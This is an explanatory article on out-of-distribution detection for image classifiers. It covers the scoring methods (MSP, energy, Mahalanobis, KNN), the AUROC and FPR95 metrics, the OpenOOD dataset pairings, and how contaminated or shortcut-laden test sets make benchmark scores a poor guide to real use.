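# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for image classifiers, and why good scores on them often fail to predict performance in use

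## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns these classes from labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs, covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle, while the much larger ImageNet-1K covers a thousand kinds of object. In use, a classifier will eventually receive a picture of something that is not on its list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify such pictures and withhold the classifier's predictions for them. Researchers compare OOD detectors on benchmarks that test how well they distinguish the images of one dataset, which count as familiar, from those of other datasets, which count as foreign. A high score on these benchmarks is often a poor predictor of how a detector performs in use.

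### From image to decision

A classifier for $K$ classes ends in a layer that puts out $K$ numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

which are all positive and add up to one. The class with the largest probability becomes the prediction. This arithmetic has no outcome that means "none of these". A classifier for cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a frog divides the full 100% between cat and dog, and one of the two wins. An extra class for everything else looks like the obvious remedy, but Liang, Li and Srikant argued against retraining on foreign examples in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017): the supply of foreign images has no end, and the cost of covering them grows out of hand.

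A classifier often assigns a high probability to its top class even when an image belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

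A detector also computes a score from the same network and compares it with a threshold. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a picture from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The top softmax probability was 0.99 for the house number and 1.0 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, so the classifier on its own would have labelled the house number as some animal or vehicle with near certainty. The negative energy, a different score computed from the same logits (its formula follows below), was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph. If the operator set the threshold at 9, the system would keep the photograph's label and withhold the house number's. It could then pass the house number to a person or switch to a cautious default.

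For the cat-and-dog classifier, a dog photograph from the same collection as the training images, but not used in training, is familiar, or in-distribution (ID). A photograph of a car from another collection is foreign, or OOD. An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. The frog is an example of semantic shift, because its true class isn't on the classifier's list and every available answer is wrong. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because its appearance has changed but "dog" is still the right answer.

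Researchers disagree on whether the blurry dog is OOD. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, list covariate shift among the things other researchers have called OOD, along with novel classes and adversarial attacks (images altered on purpose to make the network fail). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, treat the blurry dog as ID because its label is still valid. They report finding no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, including the founding papers, and define a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Nobody can check that condition directly for photographs, so in practice researchers use the test split of the training dataset as ID and a different dataset with other classes as OOD.

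### Five scores

All five scores here are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. A higher score means the image looks more familiar, and the detector accepts the image if its score reaches the threshold.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the oldest and simplest, the one Hendrycks and Gimpel used:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

The number is a misleading measure of confidence, since noise got 91%. The score relies only on the tendency of familiar images to get even higher values.

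The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x).$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with many classes. ImageNet contains groups of classes that look alike, and a classifier may split the probability for an in-distribution image among several of them. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) then drops, and the detector rejects the image even though it belongs to a known class. The largest logit is not lowered by another logit that is nearly as large.

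Energy takes all the logits together:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

This is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, because the largest term dominates the sum. Unlike MSP, it changes when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose one image produces the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another produces 5, −3 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so both get an MSP of 0.9995. Their negative energies are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both of these terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction discards much of that information.

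The remaining two scores ignore the logits and look one layer further back, at the vector of activations $h(x)$ from which the last layer computes them. Images that the network treats as similar lie close together in this space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

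$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation vector of the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Dividing by the covariance makes a given distance count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot than in directions where they vary little. The score assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class.

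Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their own network's activations and found that the classes failed a standard test of normality. Their k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) does without any assumed shape. It scales every activation vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, and takes the distance from the new image to its $k$-th closest training image:

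$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k = 50$, the value used for CIFAR-10, an image scores well only if about 50 training images are near it, so a chance resemblance to a single training image is not enough.

Some newer methods alter the activations first and then usually compute the energy score. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps every activation at a ceiling, because out-of-distribution images tend to produce a few unusually large ones. The best-known form of ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), sets the lowest activations (often the bottom 90%) to zero and amplifies the rest. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the amplifying helps but the zeroing hurts. Its method, SCALE,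 therefore keeps every activation and multiplies them all by one factor, which is larger when the strongest units supply a smaller share of the image's total activation.

### The usual test and its two numbers

Nearly all of these papers use the same procedure, which runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on dataset A, for instance on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and freeze it.
2. Feed it A's test split, as the ID images, and dataset B, as the OOD images. B must have no classes in common with A.
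3. Compute the detector's score for every image in both.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups, usually with AUROC and FPR95.
5. Repeat with other datasets in the place of B, and average.

Some methods have settings to tune, such as the $k$ in KNN. Several earlier papers tuned these on the test images, but Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they reserved 1,000 of the ID test images and 1,000 foreign images from 20 classes that do not appear in the foreign test sets.

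AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images that the detector accepts against the share of OOD images that it accepts, at every possible threshold. This area is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD image as more likely to be OOD than a random ID image. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold that a user would pick or on how rare OOD images are.

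FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures performance at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID images. It is the share of OOD images accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. Djurisic and colleagues credit the measure to Liang, Li and Srikant, who reported that their detector, ODIN, cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Ten invented scores are enough to work both out by hand.

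| Group | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID | 11.2, 9.8, 9.1, 8.0, 6.5 |
| OOD | 9.4, 7.1, 5.9, 4.4, 3.0 |

AUROC is the fraction of the 25 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher. The ID images at 11.2 and 9.8 score higher than all five OOD images, those at 9.1 and 8.0 score higher than four each, and the one at 6.5 scores higher than three. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. FPR95 is the fraction of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID images. Accepting four of the five ID images would be only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which lowers the threshold to 6.5. Two OOD images, at 9.4 and 7.1, score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

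If the lowest ID score drops from 6.5 to 4.0, that image outscores one OOD image instead of three, and AUROC falls to 19 out of 25, or 0.76. The threshold must also drop to 4.0, so four of the five OOD images are accepted as ID and FPR95 doubles to 80%. A single image matters much less in a test with thousands of ID images, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of them, whereas AUROC averages over them all.

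Most of the papers above treat ID images as the positives, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives. By their wording, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the original ten scores, catching all five OOD images means rejecting every image that scores 9.4 or lower, including three of the five ID images. That gives a rate of 60%, compared with 40% under the more common definition. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

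The two metrics diverge in real results. Sun and colleagues compared four of the five scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging over five out-of-distribution datasets.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.67 | 90.86 |
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 86.50 |
| KNN | 29.15 | 94.55 |

KNN has the best FPR95 and AUROC, though the comparison comes from the paper that proposed it. Energy and Mahalanobis are level on FPR95 but more than six points apart on AUROC. On the full SVHN dataset of house numbers, the two metrics disagree about which method is better. Liu and colleagues found that switching from MSP to energy clearly improved FPR95, from 48.49% to 35.59%, but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%. The single pair of images they chose as an illustration makes energy look better than the full dataset does.

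That table doesn't include the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report nearly the same average AUROC for the maximum logit and MSP (90.22% and 90.08%). When they trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 scene classes, the average rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with the maximum logit. This fits their explanation about look-alike classes.

### Where the test comes from, and what people take it to promise

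The protocol goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data, according to the survey, and their paper made evaluation easier by using existing public datasets as out-of-distribution images.

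Their paper tested MSP on two problems. The first was to separate the classifier's own test images into those it got right and those it got wrong. AUROC was 97% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. The second was to tell the classifier's own test images from images of other kinds. Against photographs of scenes, AUROC was 95% with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% with the CIFAR-100 one. With the digit classifier, it was 85% against letters in various typefaces. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common each group is, but they did not use FPR95. They asked later researchers to report the underlying classifier's accuracy and to test on a variety of tasks.

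The second problem became the standard test. Guérin and colleagues note that ODIN, Mahalanobis, energy and ReAct were all tested with another dataset, containing different classes, as the OOD set. The usual table of results doesn't show whether the same scores catch the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

Sun, Guo and Li describe the OOD set as a distribution that "simulates unknowns encountered during deployment time", and give the example of a car that warns its driver when it meets an object its training didn't cover. Liu and colleagues call detecting such inputs essential for deploying machine learning safely, and mention identifying rare diseases. Guérin and colleagues attribute this view to a belief that a network's knowledge is the same as what its training data contain. If that were so, detecting OOD images would be the same as detecting the network's errors.

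A reader can take an FPR95 of 20% as a forecast that the detector will stop four out of five foreign images in use, while wrongly rejecting one familiar image in twenty, only if the foreign images resemble dataset B and the familiar ones resemble A's test split closely enough for the threshold to carry over. The same conditions apply to the other natural inference from a results table, that the top-ranked detector is the one to choose. Anyone who wants fewer wrong answers, and not just fewer foreign images, also needs the classifier to be wrong on the foreign images and right on the familiar ones.

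Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the situation in use as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{test}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}}(x) + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of foreign images in the stream. They call both the mixture and $\pi$ unknown. AUROC and FPR95 do without $\pi$ altogether, and for $P_{\text{OOD}}$ the benchmark substitutes whatever datasets its designers picked.

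## The standard pairings of datasets

Researchers mostly represent $P_{\text{OOD}}$ with datasets collected for other purposes. For years the ID set was usually CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the OOD images came from the other CIFAR set, MNIST or SVHN (digits), LSUN or Places365 (scene photographs), or Textures (surface patterns). Researchers later built larger pairings around ImageNet-1K.

### The CIFAR pairings

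CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the older Tiny Images collection, so their photographs are the same size and similar in style. A detector can't use style to separate them and has to reject an apple or a bottle because it is not one of the ten kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. When the roles are reversed, the classifier is trained on a hundred classes, including pickup trucks, and the detector has to reject the ordinary trucks in CIFAR-10.

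The other OOD sets differ from CIFAR in appearance as well as in content. House numbers, handwritten digits and close-ups of fabric have their own colours, edges and backgrounds, and a detector can succeed by responding to those instead of to the unfamiliar object. Liang, Li and Srikant used a resized version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD v1.5 because the resizing left visible traces that make detection trivial.

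Researchers in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition avoid differences of style by splitting the classes of a single dataset. For example, they train on six CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other four as unknown. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is useful for studying hard cases but object that so few classes represent real use poorly. Pairing all of CIFAR-10 with all of CIFAR-100 keeps the common source without reducing the number of classes.

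### The ImageNet pairings

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) argued that methods developed on such small images would not carry over to larger problems. They trained a network on random subsets of ImageNet-1K of 50 to 1,000 classes and tested MSP each time. MSP's FPR95, by the more common definition, rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

They then assembled four OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, choosing the classes by hand. They took 110 plant species that ImageNet-1K lacks from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 50 categories from each of two scene collections, SUN and Places365. The SUN categories include forest and iceberg. They drew 10,000 images at random from each of these three selections. The fourth set is all 5,640 images in Textures.

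Huang and Li's own detector, also called MOS, sorts the classes into groups and trains the classifier to answer "others" when an image belongs to none of a group's classes. It reached an average AUROC of 90.11% on the four sets, against 79.29% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues later tested MOS on different OOD sets for the same thousand classes, and it scored lower than MSP, with 72.85% against 76.02% on the harder sets and 82.75% against 85.23% on the easier ones. They also used a different network, so the change of datasets is not the only possible cause of the reversal.

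Four other sets were meant to be harder or cleaner. One of them, ImageNet-O (2021), has 2,000 images, which its makers chose because a ResNet-50 (a widely used network design) with MSP failed to recognise them as out-of-distribution. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it, and ResNet-50 did worst. They call the set strongly biased, since its difficulty depends on how closely a classifier's mistakes resemble ResNet-50's.

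SSB-hard is the largest of the four, with 49,000 images of 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the much bigger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O has about 17,000 images from Open Images, another general collection. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein picked NINCO's 5,879 images by hand after finding wrongly included images in older OOD sets (*In or Out?*, 2023).

### How OpenOOD standardised the test

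Researchers combined the many available datasets as they liked. Zhang and colleagues charted the pairings in more than a hundred papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Scores on some tests were also above 99%, which left little room for improvement. Even papers that used the same datasets prepared the images differently.

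They addressed this with a shared codebase containing 35 methods, fixed classifiers and fixed pairings for four ID sets, which were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They ran each method once. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues replaced MNIST as an ID set with ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing. They also averaged results over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, where they used a single existing network.

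Both versions divide the OOD sets into near-OOD, which resemble the ID images closely, and far-OOD, which hardly resemble them. The table lists the version 1.5 pairings below Huang and Li's. The sizes are for the official test split or published subset, before any cleaning.

| Benchmark | ID set | Group | OOD sets (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Li | ImageNet-1K | none | iNaturalist (10,000), SUN (10,000), Places365 (10,000), Textures (5,640) |
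| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-10 | near | CIFAR-100 (10,000), Tiny ImageNet (10,000) |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-10 | far | MNIST (10,000), SVHN (26,032), Textures (5,640), Places365 (36,500) |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-100 | near | CIFAR-10 (10,000), Tiny ImageNet (10,000) |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-100 | far | the same four as for CIFAR-10 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | near | SSB-hard (49,000), NINCO (5,879) |
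| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | far | iNaturalist (10,000), Textures (5,640), OpenImage-O (about 17,000) |

Version 1.5 also specifies which OOD images a method may use before the test. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for tuning. OpenImage-O also supplies one of the test sets, as Tiny ImageNet does for CIFAR. An operator tuning a detector before deployment has no such sample of the OOD images it will encounter.

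A similar advantage shows up in methods that also train on images from outside the classifier's own dataset. The best known, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on these extra images. On CIFAR-100 it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 81.05% for the maximum logit, which uses no extra images. Although the extra images came from ImageNet classes that don't occur in the test, Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the images' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, which lack this resemblance, Outlier Exposure scored 81.41%, and several methods that use no extra images beat it.

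### Scores on the four benchmarks

The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of eight post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD v1.5, with the near-OOD average before the slash and the far-OOD average after it. ViM, the only detector not yet described, combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's activations depart from the pattern of the training images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
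|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
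| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores is two to six points on CIFAR-10 and nine to twenty-one on ImageNet-1K. ASH scores 95.7% on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K, but on the near-OOD sets it ranks a random pair of images wrongly more than one time in five. On CIFAR-100, four of the eight detectors do slightly better on the near-OOD sets than on the far-OOD ones, so the near and far labels don't always match how difficult the sets are.

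Among these eight detectors, ASH leads both groups on ImageNet-1K, the only dataset where one detector does so. On CIFAR-10, KNN leads on near-OOD and ViM on far-OOD. On ImageNet-200, plain MSP has the best near-OOD score and the second-worst far-OOD score. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and concluded that none was best throughout. They also found that methods with higher far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K tend to have higher near-OOD scores, but the near-OOD gains are smaller. They suspect this is partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

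Some of the leads are too small to mean much. The maximum logit beats energy by 0.14 points on the near-OOD sets of CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08 over the three training runs. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single network, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report AUROC and FPR95 on all four benchmarks, averaged over every OOD set. They took the figures for the older detectors from Zhang and colleagues and measured only their own method, FOLD, which scores an image by the curvature of the energy around its activations. FOLD-R also caps the activations, as ReAct does. This table gives AUROC before the slash and FPR95 after it, both in per cent.

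| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 87.4 / 43.2 | 81.6 / 57.1 |
| Energy | 90.0 / 48.2 | 80.2 / 56.3 | 87.5 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 50.5 |
| KNN | 92.2 / 27.5 | 81.7 / 56.2 | 88.5 / 40.4 | 82.6 / 48.8 |
| ViM | 91.9 / 31.7 | 79.5 / 54.7 | 86.2 / 40.0 | 84.4 / 43.3 |
| ReAct | 89.3 / 51.1 | 80.5 / 54.9 | 88.1 / 42.1 | 87.2 / 42.5 |
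| ASH | 77.4 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.3 / 42.3 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| FOLD-R | 92.3 / 30.7 | 82.2 / 50.6 | 89.1 / 38.9 | 88.0 / 40.4 |

As Zhang and colleagues word it, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when a detector catches 95% of OOD images. By this measure, ASH would reject about 82% of ID images on CIFAR-10 but 37% on ImageNet-1K, the lowest share of any detector in the table on that benchmark. Of the thirteen older detectors that Park and colleagues list, ASH has the worst AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K, so someone using CIFAR-10 results to choose a detector for a large classifier would have discarded it first.

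FOLD-R avoids such swings and has the highest average AUROC over the four benchmarks, 87.91%. The best older method, ReAct, averages 86.28%. But FOLD has a setting that works best near 1 on CIFAR-10 and near 0.2 on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues chose this setting automatically, using only ID images, FOLD-R's average fell to 86.15%, just below ReAct's.

### The choices behind a pairing

For each pairing, someone has to decide that the two sets of labels don't overlap. Huang and Li did this by going through lists of categories. Yang and colleagues relied on an earlier clean-up of the CIFAR pairings and dropped 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, 2,502 that belonged to CIFAR-100 classes, and 1,305 images from Places365.

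Class names alone don't show whether two datasets overlap. Galil and colleagues, who take their OOD classes from ImageNet-21K, had to remove "bear" because ImageNet-1K contains "brown bear", and "pool table" because most pictures of one also show pool balls, which are an ImageNet-1K class. "Hen" appears in both collections under different identification numbers.

Other cases depend on what the classifier is for. The viceroy butterfly looks almost the same as the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class, but is a different species. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. An entomologist would want the detector to flag viceroys, while the maker of a picture-sorting app might accept the label "monarch". Galil and colleagues keep such classes in the test by default and let users remove them.

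In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) classify each class of ImageNet and Places365 as ID or OOD by how close it is in meaning to the training set. There are several ways to measure that closeness, each of which produces a different benchmark, and they found that detectors' measured performance depended on which benchmark they chose.

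The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is also a matter of judgement. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues divided the datasets by content, counting pictures of objects as near and digits, patterns and scenes as far. ImageNet-1K covers so many kinds of object that they found no clear way to do this, so they looked at how well existing detectors did on each dataset and called the harder ones near. The large gap on ImageNet-1K is therefore partly a result of the grouping, because datasets on which detectors scored well were not counted as near.

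The grouping has changed over time. Yang and colleagues kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O out of the far-OOD group for ImageNet and scored them alongside ImageNet-O and a set of species photographs. A year later, Zhang and colleagues counted both as far-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues keep the version 1.5 groups for ImageNet but add an "extreme" group, which contains MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, and a "synthetic" group of artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

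These changes can reverse a ranking. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set and a ResNet-50 as the classifier in both versions, KNN scored 80.8% and MSP 69.3% on the near-OOD sets of the first OpenOOD, but KNN scored 71.1% and MSP 76.0% on those of version 1.5. Zhang and colleagues also corrected errors in the code, so the new datasets may not explain the whole reversal. The removal of ImageNet-O from the near-OOD group likely contributed. Its images had been selected because MSP on a ResNet-50 failed on them.

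The last choice is how to average results across datasets. OpenOOD gives every dataset in a group the same weight, whatever its size. If it pooled the images instead, SSB-hard would determine most of the near-OOD result, because it has more than eight times as many images as NINCO. Neither method reflects how often a user will encounter each kind of image. Huang and Li describe SUN and Places365 as covering similar concepts, so half of their four-dataset average comes from similar scenes.

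Far-OOD sets make up four of the six sets in Park and colleagues' overall averages for CIFAR, and three of the five for ImageNet. On ImageNet-1K, this weighting puts ViM narrowly ahead of the maximum logit, 84.44% to 84.33%. If the near-OOD and far-OOD groups counted equally, the same results would put the maximum logit ahead, 83.0% to 82.4%. On the near-OOD sets alone, the maximum logit leads by more than four points.

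### A test fitted to each classifier

Galil and colleagues replace the hand-drawn line between near and far with a measurement. They start from the roughly 20,000 classes of ImageNet-21K that are not in ImageNet-1K, filter them as described above, and keep those with at least 200 images. For each remaining class $\bar{y}$ they run 150 images through the classifier under test and compute the average confidence,

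$$s(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in c(\bar{y})} \kappa(x),$$

where $c(\bar{y})$ is the set of 150 images and $\kappa$ is the detector's score, usually MSP. A high average means that the classifier is confident about pictures it can't possibly label correctly, so the class is hard to detect.

They then sort the classes from easy to hard and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list. Eleven positions of the window, from the easiest to the hardest in steps of ten percentiles, define severity levels 0 to 10. The test at each level uses 50 other images from each class in the window, for a total of 50,000 OOD images. Level 5 measures how well the classifier handles OOD classes that are moderately difficult for it.

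For all 525 classifiers, detection got worse with each level and was near chance at level 10. The benchmark's design guarantees some decline, because level 10 consists of the classes the classifier had already been most confident about. Some detection methods beat MSP at some levels and did worse than it at others, so the detector that is best on average may be the wrong one for a particular use. Galil and colleagues suggest that the middle levels may matter most for an entertainment app and the hardest levels for a medical one.

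Zhang and colleagues' first of two objections is that detectors are no longer tested on the same images. Level 10 for MSP and level 10 for ASH may contain different classes, which makes their scores hard to compare. Galil and colleagues hold that comparisons between models remain valid because each model is tested on classes that are equally hard by its own measure. Such comparisons show how a classifier performs at its own weak points, but Zhang and colleagues are right that two detectors must be tested on the same set of foreign images to determine which would catch more of them.

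The second objection is the number of images the method has to process, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly all of ImageNet-21K. This is somewhat overstated, because Galil and colleagues use only 200 images per class, but with 20,000 classes the total could still reach four million. OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks have fewer than 90,000 OOD images and use the same ones for every classifier.

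A major argument for standard pairings is that they take few resources to run. The datasets are public, and post-hoc detectors need no training. OpenOOD v1.5 uses the ImageNet training set unchanged, so anyone can test a classifier that somebody else has already trained. Yang and colleagues ran most of the first version on two consumer graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues publish their training configuration files so that others can repeat the runs, and they maintain a public leaderboard.

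Because the images, classifiers and code are fixed, Park and colleagues could compare FOLD with thirteen older detectors without rerunning them. A fixed list of OOD sets also makes it harder to report only the favourable ones, a habit Yang and colleagues had complained about.

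## Known classes and visual shortcuts in the test images

Using a fixed list of OOD sets also means that every evaluation shares the flaws in their images. Some OOD images show an object from one of the classifier's own classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a lower score. Others differ from the ID images in texture, resolution or framing. These visual shortcuts raise scores because a detector can use them to reject an image regardless of what it shows.

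### Known objects in the ImageNet pairings

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who created NINCO, checked the OOD sets that other researchers used with ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from any of the thousand classes. An image counted as OOD only if it contained no such object, even in the background. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

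Some test categories overlap with an ImageNet-1K class. Huang and Li's selection from Places365 includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Other pictures belong to a category outside ImageNet-1K but also show an object from one of its classes. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, and some pictures of table knives also show a plate.

A better classifier can score worse on such images. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer (ViT, a newer network design than ResNet-50) recognised the oranges with an MSP above the threshold, so the benchmark counted an error. ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its MSP was below the threshold, so the benchmark counted a success.

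Whether "orange" is a good answer for that photograph depends on what the classifier is used for. The same is true of "monarch" for a photograph of a viceroy butterfly. Counting only the main subject of each image would give fewer known objects than the audit found.

### The best score a perfect detector can reach

Suppose an OOD set has 1,000 images and 200 of them, or 20%, are really ID. A perfect detector gives the 800 foreign images more suspicious scores than any ID test image, so it ranks all of those pairs correctly. It has no reason to treat the other 200 differently from the ID test images. In a pair of one image from each group, either is equally likely to get the more suspicious score. The AUROC is therefore

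$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

If $c$ is the share of ID images in the OOD set, the best possible AUROC is $1 - c/2$. FPR95, in its more common definition, has a similar limit. If 200 of the 1,000 images in an OOD set are ID, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 190 of those 200, so even a perfect detector gets an FPR95 of about 19% instead of zero.

The next table gives the shares that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found and the limits that follow from them. Species is a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi from iNaturalist, and SSB-easy is the companion set to SSB-hard.

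| OOD set | Share with known objects (%) | Best possible AUROC (%) | Lowest possible FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (Huang and Li's selection) | 59.5 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 | 54.2 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 73.3 | 50.7 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 39.5 |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2 | 80.9 | 36.3 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 89.9 | 19.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 | 4.7 |
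| iNaturalist (Huang and Li's selection) | 2.5 | 98.8 | 2.4 |

The worked example resembles a real case. After another team had removed four overlapping categories from Textures, 20.0% of the remaining images still showed known objects.

Published scores can exceed these limits. MOS, for example, has an average AUROC of 90.11% on Huang and Li's four sets. The audit didn't cover SUN, one of the four, but the four limits would average about 89% even if SUN contained no known objects, and about 82% if its scenes contain as many as those from Places365. The limit assumes that a known object gets the same kind of score in an OOD set as in the ID test split. MOS could exceed the limit only by scoring known objects as more likely to be OOD when they appeared in the OOD sets, which the benchmark counts as better detection. The objects may have been small or partly hidden there, or the pictures may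 have looked different in other ways.

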